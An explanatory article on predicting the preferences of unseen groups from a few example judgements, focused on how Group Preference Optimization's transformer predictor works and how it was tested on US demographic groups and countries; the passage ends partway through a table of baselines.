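# Predicting the preferences of unseen groups from a few example judgements

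## The prediction task and the ideas it rests on

Few-shot preference prediction means estimating what a group will prefer from a few of its recorded judgements. A researcher trains a model on the judgements of many groups, gives it a few from a group not used in training, and checks how well it predicts that group's other judgements. The group may be a country, a demographic category or a single person. Interest in the problem comes mostly from work on chatbots. Developers use human ratings to teach chatbots what a good answer is, and they usually pool everyone's ratings even though people disagree about which answers are good.

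In *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) used fourteen countries' answers to 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on politics, religion, technology and other subjects. They trained a small neural network on some of the countries and tested it on the others. For a new country such as Nigeria, the network reads fifteen examples of how people there answered (twenty in some experiments) and estimates their answers to other questions. Its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it makes these predictions.

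The fifteen examples are called the context examples, and the questions still to predict are called the targets. The model receives the context examples as pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$, where $x$ is an item and $y$ is the group's judgement of it. It also receives the targets as new items $x_{m+1}, \dots, x_n$, and must predict the group's judgements $y_{m+1}, \dots, y_n$.

### Two forms of preference data

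A judgement $y$ can take two forms. In surveys it is usually a distribution over answer options. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Andorra, where 15.16% of respondents said they were very interested in politics, 29.02% somewhat, 28.31% not very and 27.51% not at all. The model has to predict all four percentages.

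Checking only whether the most popular answer is right is a poor test of such a prediction. If most people answer "somewhat likely", a forecast that leans towards "very likely" is closer than one that leans towards "very unlikely", but a count of correct top answers marks both as equally wrong. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, give this as a reason to measure the distance between whole distributions. GPO's alignment score does so on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For ordered answers, the distance between the two distributions is divided by the largest possible distance, and the result is subtracted from one. A forecaster who knows nothing about Andorra and guesses 25% for every option scores 0.94 on the question above, so even a score above 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing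 what an uninformed guess would score.

The other form is one person's choice between two responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" to a chatbot. One reply draws on the user's faith, while the other is secular and says that healing takes time. People differ in which reply they want. Each record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The task is to predict, from a few of a person's records, which of two new responses that person would choose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) sets this task on three benchmarks and scores it by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the chosen response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) adds a third verdict, neutral, for people with no preference.

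Distributions suit large groups and choices suit individuals, but the distinction is not strict. Zhao and colleagues also predicted single respondents' survey answers by taking the option with the highest predicted score.

When people choose between two responses, a language model has usually written both, and its responses tend to be similar. Distributions over a fixed questionnaire largely avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. Asking a model explicitly for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. No method can learn who prefers religious replies and who prefers secular ones if no pair in the data compares the two.

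### From scores to probabilities

Most work on choices between responses starts from a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score $r$. The probability that a person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the older form of the rule, in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and wins with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Setting $p = e^r$ turns one form into the other.

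The scores come from a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, which is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot.

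Many predictors in this field work on embeddings instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a passage, and passages with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represents each prompt together with its response as 4,096 numbers. This turns even a long exchange into a single item of fixed size, so a small network can take in dozens of examples at once.

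### Why a shared reward model averages disagreement away

Suppose half of all users want the religious reply to the message about loss and the other half want the secular one. A shared reward model gives everybody the same scores, so it has a single difference $d$ between the two replies. Raising $d$ reduces the penalty on half of the records and increases it on the other half. The average penalty is $(0.31 + 1.31)/2 = 0.81$ at $d = 1$ and 0.69 at $d = 0$, which is the lowest possible value. The best-fitting shared model therefore scores the replies equally and predicts 50% for every user, even though every user has a firm preference.

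*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi et al., 2024) simulates a population of this sort. The options are numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two equally common types of user. The types agree about options up to 0.5, but above that one type prefers larger numbers and the other prefers smaller ones. As a result, they disagree on half of all pairs. A shared model can do no better than chance on those pairs, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% even if it is right about all the others. The shared model in the simulation reached 75% and gave every option above 0.5 the same score. A model that first read ten of the user's choices reached 97.2%.

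When groups differ in size, a model trained on their pooled feedback favours the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and the students who depend on the grant lose most. If 80% of users would rather read about something else, the fitted model treats every user as having an 80% chance of that preference. The feedback doesn't show that low-income students have more at stake, because each choice records only which option a person prefers.

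Collecting more data does not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited comparisons, a shared model ranks options by their average probability of beating the alternatives, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. They proposed models that output a range of scores for each response, which at least shows where people disagree. But Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a range doesn't show where a particular person falls in it.

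How much accuracy a shared model loses depends on how much people differ, and it can be hard to beat. Bose and colleagues tested several models on PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. For users absent from training, with fewer than four examples each on average, the shared model chose correctly 61.0% of the time and their personalised method 71.0%. Two other personalised methods scored 58.2% and 59.0%, both worse than the shared model. On preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the best method's lead over the shared model shrank to between two and six points, depending on the amount of training data. Current models also have much room to improve. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether models can judge responses by an individual's preferences, the best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

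### Learning how to learn from examples

Training a separate reward model for every person would avoid the averaging, but a few examples are far too little data. The model would memorise them and fail on anything else. Meta-learning addresses this by training one model on many small tasks, so that it becomes good at learning a new one. Here each group is a task. At each step of GPO's training, the program picks a group, splits its judgements at random into context and targets, has the network predict the targets from the context, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over many groups, the network learns what people have in common. It also learns which answers tend to go together, which is why it can use fifteen answers from Nigeria to predict others from there.

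Methods differ in how they adapt to a new group. With in-context learning, the examples are part of the input, and the same fixed weights produce different predictions for different examples. The network is often a transformer, the design behind modern language models, which can use information from the other input items when it processes each one. Other methods let the examples change some weights. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train a starting point that needs only a few small corrections for a new user. They use the common meta-learning terms "support set" for the context examples and "query set" for the targets.

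### What "unseen" can mean

Cai and colleagues define unseen users as people who are absent from training but provide a few preference examples afterwards. This definition does not restrict what the training data contains about the questions or about similar people, so a claim that a method "generalises to unseen groups" can be modest or ambitious depending on that data.

In the mildest case, only the group is new. GPO's surveys put the same questions to different countries, so when the network predicts Nigeria's answer to a question, its training data may well include Egypt's or India's answers to the same question. Much of the prediction can then come from how people in general answered. An experiment by Cao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. They trained language models to predict a country's answers from its name, with no context examples. When tested on questions from the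 training data but for new countries, one model (Llama 3 8B Instruct) reached a similarity of 0.886, where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing the country's name with that of a random other country lowered the figure only to about 0.83.

When the questions were also new, the same model's score dropped to 0.781, and it hardly mattered whether the country had been in training (0.777) or not (0.783 and 0.784 for two sets of countries). In this experiment, then, the unfamiliar questions accounted for the whole drop. However, the new questions covered different topics from the old ones and may just have been harder to predict. A language model has also been trained on text about most countries before fine-tuning, an advantage that a small network working from fifteen examples does not have.

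The most demanding test takes the new group from a different population, which most published tests do not do. Bose and colleagues, for instance, randomly divided the PRISM participants into seen and unseen halves, so the unseen users were new individuals from the same population. Demographic groups within one country raise a subtler problem because they overlap. Suh and colleagues trained a model on 22 American groups, none defined by age, and found that it improved on age groups almost as much as on the groups it had trained on. This is a success, but Americans under 30 also belong to groups that the training data covered, such as men and women, Democrats and Republicans, and Southerners and Northeasterners.

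Holding out a whole region comes closer to testing a model on groups unlike those in its training data. When Cao and colleagues kept eight African countries out of training, their model scored 0.881 on familiar questions, against 0.890 for a set of middle-income countries from several continents. The expected order of difficulty therefore does not always appear in the results, at least when the model can use a country's name. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers the extreme case of a person whose tastes need not match any type in the training data. It proves that a simplified transformer can still adapt correctly in the limit of unlimited data, provided that the examples record both what the person chose and how long each choice took.

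### Three sources of information about a new group

Example judgements are the most direct evidence about a group, and the only kind that can show that the group differs from its reputation. Collecting them takes people's time, so some researchers try to get more information from each one. *PERSONAJUDGE*, for example, can add a person's recorded behaviour in the rating interface and their later explanation of the choice.

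A group's name or description is easy to obtain. The models of Cao and colleagues receive only a country's name, and those of Suh and colleagues a label such as "lives in the South", so both can make predictions for a group that has never answered any questions. This works to the extent that the model has already learned about the group and the label predicts what its members want. The label may be a poor guide to what an individual wants. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot responses they preferred, they found large differences in values within every country.

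Unlabelled text is writing without judgements attached. Some researchers have trained language models on an online community's posts and then asked the model survey questions. Such text is plentiful and current, but, as Suh and colleagues note, some groups write far more online than others. Responses that a person has not yet rated are also unlabelled text, and they give no information about that person's taste until a model guesses the missing ratings.

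Zhao and colleagues added an embedded description of the group to GPO's context examples, and the predictions got slightly worse. With 80% of the US groups used for training, the alignment score fell from 0.946 to 0.926. They suspect that the small network lacks the general knowledge of the world needed to use a description of a group that was not in its training data.

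## Group Preference Optimization: how the predictor works

Zhao and colleagues released GPO in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Several later systems build on it or use it as a baseline. GPO combines a large language model, which turns text into embeddings, with a much smaller transformer, the predictor, which turns those embeddings and a group's example scores into predictions. Training changes only the predictor. Its design comes from research on estimating an unknown curve from a few measured points.

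### Origins in neural processes

Suppose someone has measured a curve at five points and wants to know its height elsewhere. An ordinary neural network would need fresh training for every new curve. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, instead trained one network on many curves, so that it could estimate a new one from a handful of points. Their network encodes each measured point $(x_i, y_i)$ as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and combines the average $r$ with the position $x$ of a new point:

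$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h(x_i, y_i), \qquad \hat{y} = g(x, r).$$

Here $h$ and $g$ are neural networks with fixed weights. A new curve changes only $r$.

The same network can complete images, with $x$ as a pixel's position and $y$ as its brightness. Garnelo and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits. When they gave it a single black pixel from the edge of a picture, which fits almost any digit, it produced the average of all the digits. As they supplied more pixels, its output came to resemble the particular digit. GPO treats a group's opinions in the same way, with $x$ as a question paired with one of its answers and $y$ as the share of the group that chose that answer. Its predictions should therefore start from what the training groups had in common and move towards the new group's opinions as it receives more examples.

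Averaging compresses all the examples into one list of numbers before the network takes the target into account. In *Transformer Neural Processes*, Nguyen and Grover (2022) replaced the average with a transformer, which can weight the examples differently for each target. They measured log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the true values. On smooth random curves like those in training, the averaging network scored 0.26 and the simplest of their three transformers scored 1.39. The two networks were almost equal in size, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

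The ranking changed on periodic curves, which repeat at regular intervals and did not appear in training. The averaging network scored −1.40 on them, better than the transformer's −3.53. A design can therefore win clearly on familiar data and lose on unfamiliar data, so testing GPO on groups that resemble the training groups cannot establish how well it predicts unusual groups. Because this test used curves rather than surveys, it does not show that GPO fails on unusual groups.

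### Preparing the data

GPO splits a survey question with three answer options into three items, each consisting of the question and one option. A group's score for an item is the share of its members who chose that option. The language model processes each item, and GPO averages the embeddings of all the item's tokens (words and word fragments). Zhao and colleagues used two open models, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B Chat. The program stores these averages, so the language model processes each item only once. Only the scores differ between groups.

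Each item then takes up one position in the predictor's input, so fifteen questions with four options each take up 60 positions. In few-shot prompting, where a language model receives the examples as text and writes an answer, the same examples would take up many hundreds of tokens. Both methods are forms of in-context learning, but a prompted language model relies on its general training, whereas GPO's predictor has trained on this one task.

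The disadvantage is that the predictor can use only the information the embeddings preserve. Alpaca and Llama process text from left to right, so the question's tokens have the same embeddings whichever option follows. If the question has 40 tokens and the option has three, only three of the 43 embeddings in the average differ between options, so the predictor has only small differences to work from. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that the average worked better than the embedding of the last token alone.

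### The training loop

Training repeats five steps:

1. Choose one of the training groups at random.
2. Choose a number $m$ of context examples at random.
3. Split the group's data at random into $m$ context examples and a set of targets.
4. Predict the group's scores on the targets from the context.
5. Compare the predictions with the real scores and adjust the predictor's weights to reduce the error.

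In the experiments, $m$ ranged from 10 to 100 so that one predictor could work with different amounts of evidence. Because the split is random, a question may be context at one step and a target at the next. The predictor therefore cannot rely on a fixed set of informative questions, and a user can give it whichever answers are available.

In symbols, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

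$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\log p_\theta\left(y_{m+1:n} \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}\right)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the predictor's weights, and $\mathbb{E}_{g,m}$ is an average over randomly chosen groups $g$ and context sizes $m$. Items 1 to $m$ are the context, and items $m+1$ to $n$ are the targets. The expression inside the brackets is the log probability that the predictor assigns to the group's real scores on the targets, given the context and the text of the targets.

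For a new group, the program runs only step 4. It embeds any new items, places the group's examples in the context and runs the predictor once.

Researchers who work with curves can generate as many as they like. Nguyen and Grover drew 16 new curves at each of 100,000 training steps, or 1.6 million in total, whereas GPO's largest training set of US groups had about 18 groups. Random splits turn each group into many different exercises, but they do not create new groups. The training objective also rewards both learning from the context and remembering how people in general answer the recurring questions, without distinguishing between them.

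### Treating the targets as independent

GPO assumes that the target scores are independent of one another given the context. The probability of all the scores together is then the product of their separate probabilities, and its logarithm becomes a sum:

$$\log p_\theta\left(y_{m+1:n} \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}\right) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m}\right).$$

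Each term on the right contains one target's text and the context, and nothing about the other targets. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) write the objective in this form in *PluralLLM*, a later system that trains GPO's predictor without pooling the groups' data.

Suppose the context leaves it unclear how religious a country is, and two targets concern prayer and religious schools. Learning the real answer about prayer would improve the estimate for schools, but GPO predicts both from the context alone. It therefore can't represent that the two scores are probably both high or both low, though each prediction may still be the best available.

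Garnelo and colleagues point out that a model with this structure cannot generate coherent samples, so it would be a poor tool for generating a complete and consistent set of answers. The alignment score evaluates each question separately, so it does not penalise this weakness.

Nguyen and Grover also built a version that feeds each target's value into the prediction of the next. It scored 1.63 on the smooth curves, against 1.39 for the version that treats targets as independent, but took 337 seconds to make predictions that the simpler version made in under three. Zhao and colleagues tried modelling the connections between targets in preliminary experiments and found no noticeable improvement, so GPO uses the simpler version. Their abstract calls the predictor "autoregressive", which usually means that a model feeds earlier outputs into later ones, but the predictor they tested does not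 do this.

### How attention turns examples into a prediction

A transformer combines information from different parts of its input through an operation called attention. Each layer computes three lists of numbers from every input position: a query, a key and a value. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{q_i \cdot k_{j'}}}.$$

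To compute $q_i \cdot k_j$, the model multiplies the matching entries of the query and the key and adds the results, so the product is large when the two are similar. The formula for $w_{ij}$, known as softmax, turns these products into positive weights that sum to one.

A toy example shows how fixed weights can give different groups different predictions. Take two context items with the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a target with the embedding $(1, 0)$. Let the embeddings serve directly as queries and keys, and the groups' scores as values. The target's product with the first item is 1 and with the second item 0. The attention weights are therefore

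$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^0}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.27.$$

Group G gave the two context items scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and group H gave them 0.2 and 0.6.

| Group | Score for item (1, 0) | Score for item (0, 1) | Calculation | Prediction for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 | 0.67 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.6 | 0.31 |

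The calculation is the same for both groups, and only the examples differ.

The target has the same embedding as the first item, but the prediction for G is 0.67 instead of 0.8 because the unrelated second item still has a weight of 0.27. A trained transformer can correct this because it learns how to compute queries and keys from its input. If it made the queries five times larger, the first item's weight would rise above 0.99 and the prediction for G would rise to about 0.80.

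The weighted average in this example must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, but strong support for one policy can be evidence of very weak support for another. In the real predictor, a high score in the context can lower a prediction, because each layer transforms the values and passes the result through a small neural network. The weights in the toy example also depend only on the items' text, while the real predictor has several layers and can also use the scores to weight each example.

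An experiment by Nguyen and Grover shows how much this second ability can matter. They built a transformer that, like the toy example, computed its attention weights from the inputs $x$ alone and used the scores $y$ only as values. Its log-likelihood on the smooth curves was 0.12, compared with 1.39 for the normal version. Because it never compared complete pairs of input and score, it could not identify the type of curve. A preference predictor has a similar problem, since a question about religion reveals little about a group without the group's answer.

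### Adapting the transformer to sets of examples

GPO leaves out positional encodings, the lists of numbers that language models usually add to each token to mark its place in the sequence. Language models use them because the order of words affects meaning, but a group's example judgements have no natural order. Fifteen examples can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion ways, and a model with positional encodings would have to learn from data that all of these mean the same thing.

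Without positional encodings, an ordinary transformer that received items and scores at separate positions could not match them. Given two items and the scores 0.8 and 0.3, for example, it could not determine which item had scored 0.8. GPO therefore joins each item's embedding and its score into one token, written $(x_i, y_i)$, where "token" means one position in the predictor's input, not a piece of text.

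Targets need tokens of the same length, but their scores are unknown, so GPO uses zero as a placeholder and writes each target as $(x_i, 0)$. A real score can also be zero, when nobody in the group chose the option. If other tokens could draw information from a target, its placeholder might affect predictions as if it were evidence about the group.

A mask prevents this. It sets selected attention weights to zero, so that every token, whether context or target, can draw information only from context tokens. With two context examples and two targets, the arrangement looks like this:

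| Token | Contents | Draws information from |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | $(x_1, y_1)$ | Context 1 and 2 |
| Context 2 | $(x_2, y_2)$ | Context 1 and 2 |
| Target 3 | $(x_3, 0)$ | Context 1 and 2 |
| Target 4 | $(x_4, 0)$ | Context 1 and 2 |

Each target also carries its own embedding from layer to layer, so the predictor retains the question it has to answer. The mask enforces the independence assumption by preventing information from passing between targets.

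### Context invariance and target equivariance

These choices give the predictor two properties that hold exactly, before any training. The first, context invariance, means that changing the order of the context examples does not change the predictions. Write $c_i$ for the context pair $(x_i, y_i)$, $t_1, \dots, t_k$ for the target items, and $F$ for the list of predictions that the network makes for them. For every reordering $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $m$,

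$$F\left(t_1, \dots, t_k;\; c_{\pi(1)}, \dots, c_{\pi(m)}\right) = F\left(t_1, \dots, t_k;\; c_1, \dots, c_m\right).$$

When the items are reordered, each must keep its score, because swapping only the scores of two items would describe a group with different preferences.

Target equivariance means that changing the order of the targets changes the order of the predictions in the same way and has no other effect. Let $C$ stand for the whole context, and suppose that $F(t_1, \dots, t_k;\; C) = (\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$. Then for every reordering $\sigma$ of the numbers 1 to $k$,

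$$F\left(t_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, t_{\sigma(k)};\; C\right) = \left(\hat{y}_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, \hat{y}_{\sigma(k)}\right).$$

If the predictor estimates 0.7 for a question about taxes and 0.2 for one about immigration, it gives the same two numbers when the immigration question comes first. The mask also guarantees that adding or removing other targets leaves a target's raw score unchanged, so a researcher gets the same score for an item whether they ask about it alone or among a thousand.

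Zhao and colleagues compared this design with a standard transformer that had positional encodings and processed the items in sequence, and GPO's alignment scores were 0.02 to 0.04 higher. The two properties concern only the order of the items, so the predictor can still give different answers when a group supplies a different set of fifteen examples, or when someone rewords a question and so changes its embedding.

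### From separate scores to a distribution of answers

The predictor scores each answer option as a separate target, so the raw scores for one question may not add up to 100%. GPO then applies softmax within each question to turn the scores into percentages that do. Suppose the raw scores for "satisfied", "somewhat satisfied" and "not satisfied" are 1.2, 0.7 and −0.5. Raising $e$ to each of these powers gives 3.32, 2.01 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum gives 56%, 34% and 10%.

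The raw scores therefore become shares only after softmax, whereas the outputs of the toy example were already shares. Softmax would flatten scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. For one answer to clearly dominate, the predictor's raw scores must be further apart than those inputs.

With two options, softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula. With more options, the ratio between any two predicted shares still depends only on the difference between their scores. The predictor may score an option without any information about the alternatives, because no information passes between targets. However, Zhao and colleagues illustrate GPO with a prompt that lists all the options before the response, and in that format each item's embedding carries some information about the others.

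All the options of a question go together into either the context or the targets. If two of three options were in the context with shares of 56% and 34%, the third would have to be 10%, and the predictor could learn to subtract instead of learning about the group.

Training such a model requires a penalty for predicted distributions that differ from the real ones. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt GPO for feedback on chatbots, and their paper, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describes the penalty as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy multiplies each real share by the negative logarithm of the predicted share and adds up the results. If the real shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, a prediction of 50%, 30% and 20% has a penalty of 0.94. A perfect prediction has a penalty of 0.90, which is the lowest possible and is above zero because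 the members of the group disagree.

### Size and training settings

GPO's predictor is a transformer with six layers. Each layer has four attention heads, so it computes four sets of attention weights and combines the results. A separate four-layer network first compresses each token from thousands of numbers to the transformer's smaller width. The small neural network inside each transformer layer is 128 units wide. Zhao and colleagues trained the predictor with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, at a learning rate of 0.0003, and used the alignment score on validation data to decide when to stop.

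Nguyen and Grover used nearly the same settings for their curves, and their network had 222,082 parameters. GPO's predictor needs more because its input is a long embedding instead of a single number, but it is thousands of times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter language model that supplies the embeddings. A small predictor takes little compute to train and run, but it lacks general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from a pretrained language model, which might help with unfamiliar cases.

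### Using the scores to steer a language model

The predictor outputs numbers, not text, so a developer who wants to influence what a chatbot writes has to connect these numbers to a language model. Zhao and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

The simpler one is best-of-$n$ sampling. The language model writes $n$ replies to a prompt, the predictor scores each of them using the group's examples as context, and the program returns the reply with the highest score. This works directly if people have rated replies on a scale, such as 1 to 7. If they have instead chosen between pairs of replies, the predictor compares every pair of candidates (120 pairs for 16 candidates), and the program returns the candidate with the highest share of wins. The language model's weights stay the same, so a developer can switch to another group by replacing the context examples. However, the language model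 has to write $n$ replies for each one that a user receives.

The other way to use the predictor is reinforcement learning, where it takes the place of a reward model. The language model writes replies, the predictor scores them for the group, and a training algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. After training, the language model writes a single reply and no longer needs the predictor. But each training run adapts the language model to one group, so serving fifty groups would take fifty runs. Group Preference Optimization criticises earlier alignment methods for requiring a separate model for each group, and this use of the predictor has the same requirement.

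Zhao and colleagues describe both procedures for long answers but test neither. In their experiments, the language model supplied the embeddings, and the predictor produced the distributions of survey answers that they scored. They write about steering language models, but they measure how well GPO predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. They leave longer responses to future work.

Ryan and colleagues later tested whether the predictor can judge longer text. Each item contained a prompt and two chatbot replies, and the predictor estimated which reply the user had preferred. They used feedback from the PRISM dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. With embeddings from three sizes of Llama model, GPO chose correctly between 54% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A shared reward model reached 68% to 71% on Chatbot Arena and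 62% to 64% on PRISM. At GPO's level of accuracy, using it for best-of-$n$ sampling would often pick a reply that the user likes less than another candidate.

The comparison put GPO at a disadvantage in some respects. GPO had only 23 Chatbot Arena users to train on, while the shared model learned from a much larger, unfiltered collection and could adjust the language model itself. Ryan and colleagues had also removed the pairs on which five language-model judges all picked the user's choice, which left the more disputed ones. A weakness of the adaptation itself is that both replies share one embedding, so nothing in the architecture ensures that swapping them reverses the prediction.

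For reinforcement learning, the available evidence again comes from surveys. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used predictors of GPO's type to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Given a survey question, Gemma estimated the share for each of the four options. The predictors estimated how each country would answer, and PPO trained Gemma to come close to these estimates, using a single reward that combined those from all countries. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two distributions match exactly, averaged 0.92 after this training, compared with 0.82 for a version of Gemma with only ordinary fine-tuning.

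This shows that reinforcement learning can bring a language model closer to the predictors, but not that Gemma came closer to the countries, because the predictors supplied both the rewards and the distributions the researchers used to measure the result. If a predictor was wrong about Nigeria, copying its error raised Gemma's score. Gemma also learned a single compromise between all the countries instead of adapting to one of them. *APPA* (2026) likewise freezes a trained predictor of this type and rewards a language model for matching its predicted distributions, on questions from the same two survey collections that Zhao and colleagues used.

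## Group Preference Optimization: tests on US groups, countries and individuals

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on US demographic groups, countries and individual survey respondents, and in each case it outperformed every method they compared it with. They did not compare it with the simple baseline of predicting that a new group will answer each question as the training groups did on average. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of GPO's success comes from the new group's examples and how much from general knowledge of how people answer.

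### The survey questions and the groups

The US data come from OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. They used it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to find out which of 60 demographic groups' opinions language models most resemble. GPO's tests used 22 of those groups and 500 multiple-choice questions on which groups often disagree. These questions make the test harder, because any method that has learned the usual answer would do well on questions where everyone agrees.

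The 22 groups are defined by region (Northeast, South), education (college graduates, people who did not finish high school), sex, income (above $100,000, below $30,000), party, ideology (liberal, moderate, conservative), race (Black, White, Asian, Hispanic) and religion (Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, atheist). These groups overlap heavily, so although a test group such as women is not itself used in training, most of its members' answers appear in the training data under other labels.

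Countries are a cleaner test because they do not share respondents. Their data come from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues used 14 of the 138 countries and 2,554 of the 2,556 questions. The countries were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China, Japan, Germany, France, Spain, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand.

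Group Preference Optimization trained the predictor on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, averaging over three random seeds. That means roughly 9, 13 or 18 training groups for the US, and roughly 6, 8 or 11 for the countries. When 80% are used for training, only about four US groups or three countries remain for testing, so one unusual country can change the average a lot.

### Two alignment scores

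OpinionQA's answers mostly have a natural order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". Numbering the options from 1 to $N$ turns them into points on a line, and the Wasserstein distance $W$ is the average number of steps that answers must move along the line to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged over the set of questions $Q$, the alignment score is then

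$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[1 - \frac{W(P_q, \hat{P}_q)}{N_q - 1}\right].$$

Here $P_q$ is the group's real distribution and $\hat{P}_q$ the predicted one.

Suppose 50% of a group chose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 15% the third and 5% the fourth, and the forecast was 25% for each. The distance is easiest to compute from running totals, which are 50%, 80% and 95% for the group and 25%, 50% and 75% for the forecast. The gaps are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to $W = 0.75$. Dividing by three gives 0.25, so the score is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$.

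An uninformed guess therefore scores 0.75, as does a forecast that the whole group will choose the first answer. The worst possible forecast, that everyone will choose the last answer, still scores 0.25. An alignment score of 0.80 on this question would be poor, although it sounds good. The score of an uninformed guess also varies between questions (it was 0.94 for Andorra's interest in politics), so a reported average needs a baseline calculated on the same questions.

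Many GlobalOpinionQA questions have options without an order, and the dataset does not record the order of those that do. For these, Zhao and colleagues followed Durmus and colleagues in using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + \hat{P})$:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_q \,\|\, M_q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{P}_q \,\|\, M_q)}\,\right].$$

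KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$ multiplies each share in $P$ by the logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding share in $M$ and sums the results. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1, and the uniform guess in the example above scores 0.69 instead of 0.75.

This score ignores how far apart two answers are. If everyone in a country answers "agree strongly", a forecast of 100% "agree" scores 0, the same as a forecast of 100% "disagree strongly". The Wasserstein version would give the "agree" forecast partial credit. GPO scores about 0.95 on the US data and 0.80 on the country data, but the two datasets use different measures, so the gap does not show that countries are harder to predict.

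### The seven baselines

The comparison used two language models from 2023, both far weaker than current models. Alpaca 7B is a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained on 52,000 instructions and responses. Llama 2 13B Chat was further trained on more than a million human preferences about helpfulness and safety. Both models supplied embeddings for GPO and were the language models in six of the seven baselines.

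| Method | What it receives about the new group | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | Nothing | None |
| Base language model | Nothing | None |
| Steered prompt | A description, such as "Northeast" | None |
| Few-shot prompt | Context examples | None |
| Fine-tuning per group | Context examples | The language model, again for each group |
| Reward model per group | Context examples | The language model and a scoring layer, again for each group |
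| In-context fine-tuning | Context examples | The language model, once, on other groups' answers |
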